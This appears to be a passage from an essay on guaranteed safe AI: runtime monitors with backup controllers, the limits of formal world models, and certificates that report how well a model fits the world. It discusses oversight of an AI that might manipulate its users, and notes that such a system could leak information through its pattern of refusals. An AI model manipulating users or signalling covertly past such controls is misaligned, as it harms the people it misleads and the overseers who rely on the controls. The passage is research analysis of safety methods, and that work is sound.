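AI systems may help by writing explicit models for people to audit, as Pan and colleagues' agent did. Two of that agent's proofs were valid but relied on wrong rules. The agent found the mistakes by taking more actions in the game, and a more powerful theorem prover wouldn't have corrected them.

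### Falling back when the model looks wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a run-time monitor with a trustworthy backup controller. As with the water tank and the racing car, this works only if the monitor raises the alarm early enough and the backup doesn't depend on the part of the model that has failed.

They also suggest approving the AI system for a limited time and verifying it again before each extension. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but they don't reduce the total risk by themselves. With ε = 0.001, each ten-step period is safe with probability at least 0.99, but the lower bound for a hundred consecutive periods is only 0.37. The extra checks help only if they use new observations to catch errors in the model.

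In 1960 the fallback was a group of people who had time to think, so Smith suggests that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system that persuades or advises people. No sensor detects that a reader has been misled, and a backup controller can't take back a message that thousands of people have read.

### How far adequate models reach

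The two sides agree more about where formal models work than the argument suggests. Smith thought they had the best chance in "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance, such as warehouse inventories and aircraft flight paths. Smith contrasted these with negotiation, teaching and anything else that depends on human intentions. Telephone companies could model connections and overall call volume, but not what people would say to each other.

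Barwise thought that modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was easy compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI now make nearly the same distinction. They propose using it for electrical grids, supply chains and secure software. They don't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless averages over many people are enough.

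Supporters and critics disagree about how much safety the approach can provide within that limit. Supporters think that many narrow guarantees could protect power stations, software and laboratories from a dangerous AI system without modelling the system's own thoughts. Critics think that the most important dangers depend on how human minds respond, and that narrow guarantees would miss them.

Supporters propose that an AI system that might manipulate its users should answer only if it can prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so each reply carries at most one bit of information that the system can choose, although the pattern of refusals over a thousand questions could still carry a thousand bits. The proposal would work for some problems in mathematics and engineering, but most questions that people ask an adviser have no unique correct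 answer, so the system would have to decline them.

For physical machines, the dispute is partly empirical, and critics have asked for a convincing demonstration. The neural model of a car brake does not yet provide one, because only eight tests support it.

### Certificates that report on the model

Recent proposals try to make the model's limits part of the result. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a University of York post, Zou (2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. World models usually don't include operating limits, uncertainty bounds or safety constraints. Zou also thinks assurance often needs causal knowledge. A network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how a drop in visibility affects a particular vehicle.

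The difference can be large. A network trained on data from human drivers who slow down in fog might learn that fog is fairly safe, which would be false for a controller that keeps its speed. Zou proposes a "structural causal world model", which is meant to support reasoning about such changes. It would let engineers inspect more of the assumptions, but they would still need experiments to show that its causal links are right.

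Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency when the 2024 proposal appeared. By early 2025, the agency's Safeguarded AI programme was funding researchers to develop a modelling language that can express both probabilities and uncertainty without known probabilities. Such a language would let engineers specify a wide model properly, but they would still need another way to determine how wide it has to be.

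Delgrange addresses that question more directly and proposes a verifier that can issue a certificate at any time. The certificate covers both whether the specification holds and how well the abstraction represents the environment. The agent updates the estimate of how well the abstraction fits as it collects data, and the verifier can mark a route as uncertified if there is too little evidence for it. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed.

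A two-part certificate would prevent some misunderstandings even with current methods. For the CartPole model of Delgrange and colleagues, it would show the low failure probability next to an error bound far above 1, so readers could see that the probability is not a guarantee about the simulator, let alone a physical cart.

A certificate of this kind might also have helped at the radar station. The system was new and had presumably recorded few large groups of returns, so its output for them should have counted as uncertified. The training tape would have been harder to detect, because its data were designed to look like a real attack.
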